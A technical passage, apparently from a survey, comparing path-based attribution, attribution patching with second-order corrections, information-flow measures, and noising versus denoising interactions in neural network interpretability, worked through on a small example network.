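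An average derivative measures sensitivity, so it need not be a share of the output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan argued that such measures give unintuitive results because they lack *completeness*, the property that scores add up to the change in the output. Leino and colleagues replied that they saw no reason to require completeness of a measure of sensitivity. They pointed to voting theory, where only one of two common indices of a voter's power is complete, and the better choice depends on how independent the votes are.

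### Influence paths

A unit's influence doesn't show how the signal reached the unit or where it went next. In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) used the chain rule to score whole paths. An LSTM is a recurrent network that uses gates to control what it stores and forgets. They wanted to know how the grammatical number of a subject, such as "boys", reaches the prediction of a verb, such as "run". They measured the output as the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.

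For the baseline, they replaced the vector that represents the subject with the midpoint between its singular and plural versions. Only the subject's grammatical number changes along the line from this baseline to the real sentence. The influence of a path p is then

influence of p = E[Π (over edges m → n on p) ∂n/∂m]

where the average runs over the line. Its nodes can be whole gates or single neurons.

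Lu and colleagues required any natural division into paths to conserve influence, meaning that the path scores add up to the influence of the input. They describe the chain rule as one such division. Using it, they found that a single path through the gates carried most of the effect of the subject's grammatical number.

### Influence patterns and greedy search

BERT, an early transformer language model, has too many paths to list. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021) counted at least a million paths per sentence when each node is the representation of one token at one layer, and at least 10^11 when attention heads and skip connections are separate nodes. They therefore scored *patterns*. A pattern is a sequence of nodes that stands for every path that visits those nodes in that order, whatever route it takes between them.

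The influence of a pattern is the total influence of its paths. Their chain-rule proposition gives this total without listing the paths:

influence of pattern [π₁, …, π_n] = E[∂π₂/∂π₁ × ∂π₃/∂π₂ × … × ∂π_n/∂π_(n−1)]

Each derivative here sums over every route between two successive nodes. The proposition holds because any path through a middle node is a route to that node followed by a route from it. Multiplying the sum over the first routes by the sum over the second therefore includes every combination exactly once. In the four-path network, the pattern [a, d] covers both paths from a, and its influence is the average of 1 − α, or ½.

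*Guided pattern refinement* searches for a strong pattern. It starts with a pattern that contains only the source and the target, and therefore covers every path between them. It tries each node in the first layer, keeps the one that gives the pattern the most influence, and moves to the next layer. Once it has chosen one token position per layer, it repeats the process to choose between the attention heads and the skip connection at each step. If the input word has a negative influence overall, it looks for the pattern with the most negative influence instead.

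A greedy search like this can miss the strongest path. If two strong paths through a node have opposite signs, the node's total influence may be close to zero, and the search will skip it. As a check, Lu and colleagues drew 1,000 random patterns for each of 100 words, and the pattern from the search was stronger than almost all of them. This is a weak test because a random path through a large network is usually unimportant, and it doesn't show how close the search came to the strongest pattern.

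### Complete Path Contribution

Liu and colleagues define a path's contribution as the integral C(p) above and state that it is mathematically equivalent to influence paths. The one difference is that a path's influence is an average derivative, which must be multiplied by the change in the input, x_i − x′_i, to give a share of the output.

The definition extends from paths to any *subnetwork*, meaning any selection of nodes and edges. A subnetwork's contribution is the sum of the contributions of all input-to-output paths that stay within it. Several existing scores are special cases. The total for all paths from one input is that input's integrated gradient, and the total for all paths through one neuron is *neuron conductance*, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed. Computing any subnetwork's contribution with N integration steps takes N backward passes, because a program can set the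 gradient to zero wherever a path would leave the subnetwork.

The main theorem, *hierarchical completeness*, applies when the paths of a subnetwork are divided into groups that don't overlap. The groups' contributions then add up exactly to the subnetwork's contribution. If the subnetwork is the whole network, they add up to the change in the output from the baseline to the input.

| Division of the four-path network | Contributions | Sum |
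|---|---|---|
| By input | a: ½, b: ½ | 1 |
| By edge into d | a → d: 1, b → d: 1, c → d: −1 | 1 |
| By path | 1, −½, −½, 1 | 1 |

The groups must cover every path exactly once. Node c contributes −1, which is not the total change, because the two direct paths bypass it. Adding the contributions of a, b and c gives 0, because this counts both paths through c twice.

Liu and colleagues present hierarchical completeness as new, and say that the papers on influence paths and patterns neither state nor derive it. The mathematical step is small, since the proof only regroups a finite sum. Lu and colleagues already required the paths to add up to the influence of the input, and a pattern already gave the total for any sequence of nodes. Liu and colleagues make a more useful advance in applying the theorem. Because paths, edges and neurons all divide the same total, an analyst can measure how much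 positive and negative contributions cancel at each level and compare the amounts directly.

Even with completeness, the scores depend on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a = 0 and b = 1, and the input is again a = b = 1. Only a changes, so b stays at 1 along the line and the path a → c → d contributes −1, twice as much as before. The direct path from a contributes 1, so the total is 0, as completeness requires, because the output is 1 at both the baseline and the input. Liu and colleagues accept this dependence and say that different baselines correspond to different questions.

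The scores also depend on the choice of a straight line. If we instead start from zeros and raise a to 1 before raising b, the path a → c → d contributes 0, because b is still 0 while a is changing, and the path b → c → d contributes −1. The contributions of all paths still sum to 1. The straight line gives these two paths −½ each because it raises both inputs at the same rate.

### Finding the strongest paths

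With a single input and no averaging, the strongest paths are easy to find. Taking logarithms turns a product of derivatives into a sum, so the strongest path is the longest route through a graph whose edges have length log |derivative|. Known algorithms find the k longest routes in time polynomial in k and the size of the network. With averaging, each path's score is a sum of products, one for each integration step, so this method no longer works.

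Liu and colleagues search with upper bounds instead:

1. Work backwards from the output. For each node and each integration step, record the largest absolute product that any route from that node to the output has at that step.
2. Keep a queue of partial paths. For each one, multiply the absolute product so far by the recorded maximum at every step, and add up the results. No completion of the partial path can have a larger absolute score than this bound.
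3. Take the partial path with the highest bound and extend it by every possible next node. Put each longer partial path back in the queue with its new bound, and each complete path with its exact absolute score.
4. When a complete path reaches the front of the queue, return it. Nothing left in the queue can beat it.

The search returns paths in order of strength, so an analyst can stop at any point and still have the strongest ones. In the largest network tested, which had twelve hidden layers of 128 neurons, it found the top 100,000 of about 1.5 × 10^28 paths in 11 minutes on a laptop. In the tests, running time at first grew more slowly than the number of paths requested, then became roughly proportional to it near 100,000. Layer-by-layer searches did much worse. In the three-layer classifier, a search that followed the most important neurons had to list about 10,000 times as many paths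 as requested before it had found all the strongest ones.

The speed is an empirical result with no worst-case guarantee. Running time grew more than proportionally with depth, and the twelve-layer run reached 80 GB of memory on a machine with 36 GB. Storing all the neuron-level derivatives between one pair of layers in GPT-2 small would take 2.5 TB. Liu and colleagues suggest calculating the derivatives as needed, which would save memory but take longer.

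### Agreement with Shapley values

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. To apply it to paths, we start with the counterfactual signal on every path and switch the paths to the reference signal one at a time, in random order. A path's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that path is switched.

In the four-path network, switching a direct path always raises the output by 1. Switching a → c → d lowers the output by 1 if b → c → d already has its reference signal, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so this path's Shapley value is −½. All four Shapley values therefore equal the path contributions.

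According to Liu and colleagues, this agreement is guaranteed only if the output is *multilinear* once each path has its own copy of the input, meaning that the output is a sum of products in which no copy is raised to a power. A network with output c = a²b fails this condition. When both inputs rise from 0 to 1, the path from a contributes ⅔ and the path from b contributes ⅓, while the Shapley values are both ½. Both pairs add up to 1, so completeness alone doesn't determine which is right.

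Liu and colleagues also describe the Shapley value as the plain mean of a path's effect over every state of the other paths. That is true of the four-path network but not in general. If the output is the product of three signals that rise from 0 to 1, a path has an effect only when both of the others are on, which is one of their four states, so the plain mean is ¼. But each path is turned on last in a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is ⅓, which is also its path contribution.

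Path contributions take far less computation than exact Shapley values. With k paths, an exact Shapley value requires the path's effect in each of the 2^(k−1) states of the other paths, which is more than 500 million states for 30 paths. Most trained networks are not multilinear, so Liu and colleagues treat the contribution as a representative summary of a path's effects in different states of the network. In their digit classifier, the contributions were close to the Shapley values.

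### Attribution patching for edges

Much of the work on language models uses *attribution patching*, a rougher gradient score that needs no integration. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing that activation. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas activation patching takes a forward pass for each replacement.

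Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the idea to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), and called the method *edge attribution patching* (EAP). Because the residual stream is a sum, replacing the signal on the edge from u to v changes the input of v by the difference between two outputs of u. The estimated effect is

EAP score of u → v = (u_r − u_c) · ∂M/∂v_in

Here u_r and u_c are the outputs of u on the reference and counterfactual inputs, v_in is the input to v, and M is the output measure. The dot means multiplying matching entries and summing the results. The gradient comes from the reference run. The two forward passes supply every u_r and u_c, and the backward pass supplies every gradient, so scoring all the edges takes only multiplication.

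EAP then ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k as the circuit. Unlike ACDC, it scores every edge in the full network, so its scores don't depend on earlier removals. It can't use the KL divergence from the full network's output as its measure, because that divergence is at its minimum in the unaltered network. Its gradient there is zero, so every edge would score zero. The 2023 experiments used measures specific to each task instead.

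Hanna and colleagues added integrated gradients to EAP to make the resulting circuits more faithful. This version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m inputs on the line between the counterfactual input x_c and the reference input x_r:

EAP-IG score of u → v = (u_r − u_c) · (1/m) Σ (k = 1 to m) ∂M/∂v_in at x_c + (k/m)(x_r − x_c)

In a language model, the points on the line are blends of the vectors that represent the two texts.

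| Edge in the four-path network | EAP | EAP-IG with many steps |
|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 |
| b → d | 1 | 1 |
| a → c | −1 | −½ |
| b → c | −1 | −½ |
| c → d | −1 | −1 |

The EAP scores of the four edges leaving the inputs add up to 0, while their EAP-IG scores add up to 1, the correct total. Each EAP score is still exactly the effect of patching that edge alone in the reference run. The EAP sum is wrong because the two edges into c interact, so better estimates of the separate effects would not correct it.

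EAP-IG is not complete in general, because it multiplies the total change in a signal by the average gradient. Complete Path Contribution instead multiplies the change by the gradient at each step and adds up the results. Suppose that c = a², d = c² and a rises from 0 to 1. The only path contributes 1, the whole change in d, but the EAP-IG score of the edge c → d approaches ⅔ as the number of steps grows.

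### Where a first-order estimate fails

Attribution patching assumes that the output measure changes in a straight line as the activation changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined the error this causes. If patching changes an activation a by δ, the true effect on the measure M is

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. H, the *Hessian*, is the matrix of second derivatives, so the second term accounts for how the slope changes in the direction of the patch. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the patch's size.

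In the four-path network, replacing the signals on both paths through c in the reference run raises the output by 1. The first-order estimate is 2, because each path alone has an effect of 1. Adding the second term, −1, corrects the estimate exactly.

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises after the patched component, as the rest of the network responds to the patch. Earlier corrections targeted the component itself, for example the curve of a neuron's activation function. Across three models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the component's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

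The method calculates the second term for the whole network. Calculating all of H would take far too much compute, but a second backward pass can produce the product Hδ, called a *Hessian-vector product*, directly. The correction can overshoot when the patch is large, so the method also splits the patch into K equal steps and corrects each one. In theory, this reduces the bound on the remaining error in proportion to 1/K².

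They tested attention heads and other components in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, and measured error against exact activation patching. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the two-name task that Wang and colleagues used, "facts" is factual recall, and "greater-than" requires an answer larger than a number in the prompt.

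| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.41 | 0.62 | not reported | not reported |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | too costly |
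| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | too costly |

The gains from the one-step correction vary widely. Zhang and Wang write that it reduces the error on attention heads by 72–90%, but only one of their fourteen main comparisons across models and tasks shows a reduction that large. The error more than doubled on the names task in Pythia-410M, where the patch was too big for a single step. On factual recall, large errors remained even after five steps.

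Zhang and Wang use integrated gradients differently from EAP-IG. They move one head's activation along a line while leaving the rest of the network's inputs unchanged. With enough steps, this gives the exact effect of patching that head. But it requires separate backward passes for every head, which they estimate would take about 25 days per task on one GPU for the models with 8 billion or more parameters. The one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours.

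A correction can matter most for components near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a *reliability score*, the size of the second term divided by the size of the first, to flag doubtful estimates. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. They report that correcting only the flagged components in GPT-2 achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. It is hard to see how this saves so much with a one-step correction, because the reliability score already requires the second term, which is the correction itself. Screening makes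 more sense as a way to decide which components need several steps.

The correction estimates the effect of patching each component alone. Patching two components together adds a term for their interaction. Calculating this term for every pair would take a number of Hessian-vector products quadratic in the number of components.

### Whether a gradient score is an intervention

Liu and colleagues call gradients "inherently causal". The argument is that a derivative is the limit of a series of interventions. Each intervention changes a node's value slightly and holds fixed everything else that doesn't depend on it. As the change gets smaller, the ratio of the change in the output to the change in the node approaches the derivative. For a path, each integration step amounts to a very small path patch, in which the input changes slightly and each node on the path responds only to the change that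 arrives along the path. The path contribution is the sum of these small effects. The contributions add up exactly because interactions between paths become negligible when the changes are small enough.

Zhang and Wang instead treat activation patching as the "gold-standard causal metric" and the gradient as an approximation to it, so any difference between the two counts as an error in the gradient. In the four-path network, replacing the signal on a → c → d changes the output by 1 or by 0, depending on the state of the other path through c, but never by ½. Someone who wants to predict what removing a path will do needs the patching effect in that particular setting, because the contribution of −½ would give the wrong prediction.

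But patching also gives two different scores for this path, and neither is a fair share of the total. Patching and gradient scores disagree partly because a patching score measures the effect of one specific replacement, while a path contribution is the path's share of the change in the output as the input moves from the baseline to its final value. The corrections that Zhang and Wang propose bring gradient scores closer to patching effects, so they can also move the scores further from adding up to the total change. EAP without averaging is harder to defend as a causal measure in its own right, because it uses the slope at one input to estimate the effect of a large change.

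Liu and colleagues also argue that patching makes one large change, which can push a network outside its normal operating range, while integrated gradients makes many small ones. But the inputs along the way may still be unrealistic. The midpoint that Lu and colleagues used between a singular and a plural noun usually matches no English word, and a half-faded image may resemble nothing in the training data. Leino and colleagues objected to integrated gradients for this reason in 2018, arguing that a network behaves unpredictably on such inputs. The weakness of path patching is that it combines activations from two inputs in a single run, although both inputs are real. A gradient method runs the whole network on one input at a time, but that input may be artificial.

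## What must hold for a path score to describe information flow

Patching and gradient scores give a path different amounts of credit, but both measure how the output responds when the signal on the path changes. Researchers often want to conclude further that the path carries a particular piece of information. In the two-name task, for example, GPT-2 small should choose "Mary" over "John". A researcher might find that replacing the signal between two attention heads lowers the score of "Mary". It is a further claim that this signal carries the fact that "John" has already appeared twice.

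*Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2019) describes the same ambiguity in neuroscience, where "information flow" can mean either the movement of information about a chosen variable, which the paper calls the *message*, or the influence of one brain area on another, whatever the content of the signal. One example is whether people use their knowledge of how to handle a tool when they recognise it. If they do, information about the tool's identity should reach the motor cortex before it reaches the area for recognising objects, and otherwise it should reach the motor cortex second. Finding that the two areas influence each other would not settle the question, because the hypotheses differ over the route of one particular message.

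A path score measures influence. If the reference and counterfactual inputs differ in exactly one respect, the score may also show where information about that difference travels, but this interpretation needs further assumptions.

### Information flow under intervention

Mutual information cannot serve as a measure of flow by itself, because two variables can share information without either affecting the other. Ay and Polani proposed a causal version in 2008. As O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, restate it, the information flow from U to V is

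I(U → V) = Σ_u p(u) Σ_v p(v | do(u)) log₂ [p(v | do(u)) / p̄(v)]

p̄(v) = Σ_u p(u) p(v | do(u))

An experimenter sets U to each of its values as often as that value normally occurs, and records the distribution of V for each one. The flow is the average KL divergence of these distributions from their overall mean, p̄. If setting U never changes V, the flow is zero.

In the four-path network (c = ab and d = a + b − c), d is 1 unless a and b are both 0. Suppose the data contain only the inputs a = b = 1 and a = b = 0, equally often. Then d always equals a, so their mutual information is 1 bit. Intervening on a breaks its correlation with b. Setting a to 1 always makes d equal to 1, while setting a to 0 makes d equal to b, which is still 1 on half of the inputs. The information flow from a to d is about 0.31 bits. The mutual information is higher because a also predicts b in the data.

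O'Shaughnessy and colleagues avoid this discrepancy between information flow and mutual information by training a model that generates images from statistically independent factors. They prove that the information flow from these factors to a classifier's output equals the mutual information between them, and warn that mutual information is only a correlational measure when the factors are not independent. Neurons in one layer of a trained network share inputs and are seldom independent, so the equality rarely applies to them.

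The flow of 0.31 bits also differs from the patching score, which is zero because replacing a with 0 in the reference run leaves d at 1. Both come from intervening on the same node, but the flow averages over the values of b, whereas the patching score applies only when b is 1.

### Following a message through the network

Venkatesh and colleagues wanted a definition of information flow for recordings of brain activity, where intervening is difficult, so they used only observed signals. They required that information about a message never vanish from the system at one step and reappear at a later one.

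The simplest definition, under which an edge carries the message M whenever its signal has nonzero mutual information with M, fails this requirement. Let M and K be independent fair coin flips. One edge sends K, and another sends a bit that is 1 exactly when M and K differ. Neither signal alone reveals anything about M, but a later node can recover M from both. Under this definition, M disappears when the two signals are sent and reappears when the later node recovers it.

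Their solution is to consider other edges at the same time. An edge E has *M-information flow* if there is some set E′ of edges in the same layer for which

I(M; signal on E | signals on E′) > 0.

In other words, an observer who already knows the signals on E′ must be able to learn something more about M from E. Both edges in the coin example now meet the definition. Venkatesh and colleagues prove that this definition guarantees an unbroken path of flow between suitably defined input and output nodes.

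Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, adapted the definition to neural networks. A neuron sends the same activation along all its outgoing edges, so they measure the flow at each node V and then multiply by the size of the edge's weight w:

F_M(V) = max over V′ of I(M; activation of V | activations of V′)

F_M(edge) = |w| × F_M(V)

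Here V′ ranges over sets of nodes in the same layer. They describe the multiplication by |w| as a heuristic.

Two counterexamples show that information flow can differ from the effect of an intervention. In the first, a neuron has a large flow because its activation is strongly correlated with the message M, but removing it changes nothing because all its outgoing weights are zero. In the second, a neuron acts as a gate. It receives M, which is 0 or 1, plus a control signal W that is independent of M, and outputs zero whenever the sum is negative. The neuron passes M on if W is 0 and always outputs zero if W is below −1. Removing W therefore changes how the output depends on M, although W contains no information about M.

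A path score doesn't have the first problem, because a path includes every step to the output and a zero weight anywhere along it makes the score zero. The gate is harder to handle. Zero ablation of W can have a large effect, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that M travels through W. Patching from an input that differs only in M gives W a score of zero, because W has the same value on both inputs. That score is correct in that W doesn't carry M, but it doesn't show that M depends on W.

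### Whether flow predicts the effect of removing an edge

Since no general theorem connects information flow with interventions, Venkatesh and colleagues tested the connection in small classifiers. They tracked information about the correct label, which makes the classifier accurate, and information about a protected attribute such as sex, which makes it biased. For each of these two messages, they compared the flow on every edge with the change in accuracy or bias after removing that edge.

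To estimate the flow, they trained a second classifier to predict the message from the activations. If the message is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and this classifier is right 90% of the time, the activations contain at least 0.53 bits of information about it. They obtained conditional information by subtracting one estimate from another. The flow values are only approximate, because the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound.

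The experiments used synthetic data, census records of income, and images of handwritten digits, with 100 networks trained on each dataset from different starting weights. The table shows the correlation between the flow on an edge and the change in the output. A value of −1 would mean that the drop in accuracy or bias increased exactly linearly with the flow. For the digits, the first layer is the first hidden layer, because Venkatesh and colleagues left out the input pixels to save computation.

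| Data and network | Accuracy, first layer | Accuracy, last layer | Bias, first layer | Bias, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one hidden layer | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.47 | −0.03 |
| Income, one hidden layer | −0.77 | −0.11 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
| Income, two hidden layers | −0.57 | −0.04 | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| Digits, five hidden layers | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.04 | +0.12 |

The strongest correlation, −0.77, accounts for about 59% of the variance. In the digit networks, no layer had a correlation stronger than −0.19, which accounts for less than 4%. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that removing one edge hardly affects a network of that size. They think the results in the last layer are weak because the two output neurons carry the same information and each edge reaches only one of them.

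The flows also guided edits to the networks. In the synthetic networks, gradually weakening the parts with the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by 2. Weakening the parts with the lowest ratio increased bias and reduced accuracy. In the smaller income network, weakening parts at random gave results between the two.

One version of the experiment scored each path by its weakest edge, on the reasoning that a path can carry no more than that edge allows, and weakened the highest-scoring paths. On the larger income network, the trade-off between bias and accuracy was similar to that from weakening single edges.

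Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that flow can suggest where to intervene. The editing results support this for small networks, but the correlations don't justify using flow to predict the effect of removing a given edge. The edge score also includes the size of the edge's weight, and removing an edge with a larger weight tends to change the output more, whatever information the edge carries. Part of the correlation may therefore come from weight size rather than information flow.

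### Why noising and denoising differ

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact relation between noising and denoising scores. It divides the signals in a transformer layer into one component's output and everything that bypasses that component. For an attention head, the bypass is the skip connection and the other heads in the layer; for an MLP block, it is only the skip connection.

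Let Y(s, t) be the output measure when the component has its value from input s and the bypass has its value from input t. With two inputs, there are four possible runs:

- Y(ref, ref) is the ordinary reference run.
- Y(cf, ref) is the noising run.
- Y(ref, cf) is the denoising run.
- Y(cf, cf) is the ordinary counterfactual run.

Noising measures what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the *pure indirect effect* (PIE):

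NIE = Y(ref, ref) − Y(cf, ref)

PIE = Y(ref, cf) − Y(cf, cf)

Both replace the same component, but in the first the bypass has its reference value and in the second its counterfactual value. Subtracting PIE from NIE gives the *interaction effect* (INT):

INT = Y(ref, ref) − Y(ref, cf) − Y(cf, ref) + Y(cf, cf)

So NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction effect measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of everything around it. Adding the *pure direct effect*, Y(cf, ref) − Y(cf, cf), which is the effect of changing only the bypass, gives the total change in the output:

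total effect = PIE + pure direct effect + INT

For node a in the four-path network, node b serves as the bypass. The output is 0 when a and b are both 0, and it is 1 in the other three runs, so NIE = 1 − 1 = 0, PIE = 1 − 0 = 1, and INT = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The same calculation for the two paths from a shows where the interaction comes from.

| Part | NIE (noising) | PIE (denoising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
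| Node a | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Path a → d | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Path a → c → d | −1 | 0 | −1 |

All of the interaction arises on the path through c, where the network multiplies a by b.

Authors define the natural indirect effect (NIE) in opposite ways. Pearl's NIE starts from the old treatment and changes only the mediator, the variable in the middle of the path. His NIE is the PIE in this report if the old treatment is the counterfactual input, and the noising effect with its sign reversed if the old treatment is the reference input.

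The NIE and PIE are both path-specific effects, measured from different starting points. If the two inputs swap roles, the NIE and PIE also swap, with their signs reversed, while INT stays the same. Vaidyanathan and colleagues present the PIE as the effect that travels only through the component, and the interaction as something that noising adds to it, but this symmetry gives no mathematical reason to prefer one direction. The PIE is "pure" only relative to a network whose other parts are in their counterfactual state, and it is no closer than the NIE to describing what the component does on the reference input.

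With gradient scores, the path contributions from node a add up to ½, the average of its NIE and PIE, because moving a and b together at the same rate splits their interaction equally between them.

### What determines the size of the interaction

Let δ_M be the difference in the component's output between the two inputs, δ_B the difference in the bypass, and Ψ the function that computes the output measure from the sum of the two. The four runs are the corners of a parallelogram, which one reaches by adding δ_M, δ_B, both or neither to the counterfactual state. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that if Ψ is smooth,

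INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (greatest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram, and ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The curvature at a point is the largest second derivative, in absolute value, along any direction.

The proof uses the slope of the output as the component moves from its counterfactual to its reference value. Adding up this slope gives the PIE when the bypass has its counterfactual value, and the NIE when it has its reference value. INT is therefore the accumulated change in slope as the bypass moves from one value to the other, which a mixed second derivative measures. The correction that Zhang and Wang use for attribution patching also contains a matrix of second derivatives, but multiplies it on both sides by the same component's change, so it describes how the slope changes along a single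 patch with the bypass held fixed.

In the four-path network, a and b each change by 1, and the mixed second derivative of d is −1 everywhere. Multiplying the two changes by this derivative gives the INT of −1, whose absolute value equals the bound.

Two conditions each guarantee that INT is zero, even if Ψ is not smooth:

- The component or its bypass has the same value on both inputs.
- The effects of moving the component and moving the bypass simply add up everywhere on the parallelogram. This includes every case in which the downstream computation is linear there, apart from a constant.

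The interaction was very small in networks compiled from known programs and in tasks whose two inputs were nearly identical. The bound is consistent with the second finding, because similar inputs usually make both differences small. But the bound limits only the interaction's absolute size, and the effects under study can shrink just as quickly. For example, if the counterfactual input in the four-path network is a = b = ½, the interaction falls from −1 to −¼ and the total effect falls from 1 to ¼, so the two are still equal in magnitude. Patching also detects fewer components when the inputs are very similar.

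### Patching several parts together

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then treat the high-scoring ones as a group. Patching a group brings in further interactions. If an analyst noises components A and B together, then

joint effect = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A and B) − Y(none)

where Y(A) is the output after noising A, and so on. For nodes a and b in the four-path network, both NIEs are zero and the joint effect is 1, so the *cross-interaction* xINT accounts for all of it. An analyst who ranked the inputs by their single effects would discard both.

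Larger groups have one such term for every subset of two or more components. A group of n components has 2^n − n − 1 of these subsets, or 1,013 for ten components and about 67 million for 26. Measuring the NIE, PIE and INT of every component doesn't reveal these terms, so scores for individual components cannot predict how faithful a whole circuit will be.

The same terms are why path scores from patching don't sum to the total change in output. In the example, the noising scores of the four paths sum to 0, although the output changes by 1. The difference comes from the cross-interaction of 1 between the two paths through c.

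### Causes that show no effect

A real cause can also have a score of zero. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. In the theory's simplest form, E depends on C if E would not have happened without C. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would shatter it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by this test neither rock caused the damage. Philosophers call such cases *overdetermination*.

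Nodes a and b in the four-path network behave like the two rocks. More generally, if two neurons can each raise a third almost to its maximum on their own, removing just one makes little difference. This can happen even when the two have different functions. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones, both of which promote country names. On a narrow set of questions, each could hide the other's contribution.

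In *preemption*, one cause acts and another stands ready. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's passes through empty air, but it would have broken the bottle if she had missed. A small network makes the consequences for patching concrete. The input x feeds a main node p and a backup node q, and p also switches q off:

p = x

q = x(1 − p)

y = p + q

The reference input is x = 1, which gives p = 1, q = 0 and y = 1. The counterfactual input is x = 0, which makes all three zero.

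| Part patched | Effect by noising | Effect by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Node p | 0 | 1 |
| Node q | 0 | 0 |
| Path x → p → y | 1 | 1 |
| Path x → p → q → y | −1 | 0 |
| Path x → q → y | 0 | 1 |

If q is a perfect backup for p, noising p has no effect because q takes over, and simple ablation misses both. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the main cause and miss only the backup, but this is true only if the backup is incomplete. Path patching separates p's direct effect from its effect through suppressing q, which cancel exactly when the backup is perfect.

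Node q is 0 on both inputs, so its effect is zero in both directions and its INT is also zero. Its effect appears only when the analyst restores the path x → q → y while p keeps its counterfactual value. That run sends x = 1 to one node and x = 0 to the other, a combination that no real input produces. Whether q counts as part of the mechanism depends on the claim being made. No information about x flows through q on any real input, but q does affect what happens when someone removes p.

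Mueller recommends switching components on as well as off, which extends the advice of Heimersheim and Nanda to use both noising and denoising. Each test alone misses some effects. When either of two signals is enough, noising them one at a time shows no effect, but denoising them one at a time does. When the output needs both signals, as in y = ab, noising one shows an effect, but denoising only one does not. Injecting a high value into q, rather than a saved one, would reveal the backup. A complete search would have to test every combination of components, so Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise.

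It is unclear how often overdetermination hides causes in large language models. Mueller points out that networks are highly redundant, since researchers can remove many weights with little loss of performance, and that earlier studies had found preemption. But in 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. In 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions among GPT-2 heads with overlapping functions, so such heads can hide at least part of one another's effect.

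Mueller objects to accepting a few missed components in such a large search, because the omissions would not be random. If networks encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, patching would systematically understate the role of the components behind the more redundant kinds.

### Chains that do not connect

Information flow along a path also requires more than a series of strong links. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have been safe without it.

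A middle node might receive one message from node a and another from node b, while the output depends only on the message from b. The links from a to the middle node and from the middle node to the output are both strong. Measuring each link by its effect on the next node would therefore produce a path that starts at a, even though no message from a reaches the output.

If B depends on A and C depends on B, then C is guaranteed to depend on A when A can bring about every value that B can take and every causal path from A to C goes through B. Mueller, who takes these conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, expects them to fail for most neurons and attention heads, since each receives many inputs and has many routes around it. Path patching avoids the problem by testing the whole path as one unit.

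Measuring only effects on the final output can miss earlier parts of the model that feed into a component. An earlier study of Pythia-70M, a small language model, found a component that recognises sequences such as 1, 2, 3, but the circuit for the final answer showed nothing leading into it. Mueller measured effects on the component's own activation instead and found earlier parts that explain how the model builds it. The first layer detected particular numbers, the next detected sequences of numbers, and the one after that detected increasing sequences.

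### Measuring the interaction instead of removing it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against ranking components by PIE to exclude INT. A component that works only in combination with others can have a PIE near zero, as several important heads in GPT-2 do, and the ranking would drop it. They recommend reporting the interaction as a separate finding, as epidemiologists do. In one study they cite, alcohol raised the risk of a stomach infection in younger people and lowered it in older ones, a difference that a single average effect would have hidden.

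A negative INT with a positive PIE suggests that other components can do the same job as the one being tested. A positive INT with a PIE near zero suggests that the component depends on the others. Both interpretations need testing, because different relationships between components can produce the same sign.

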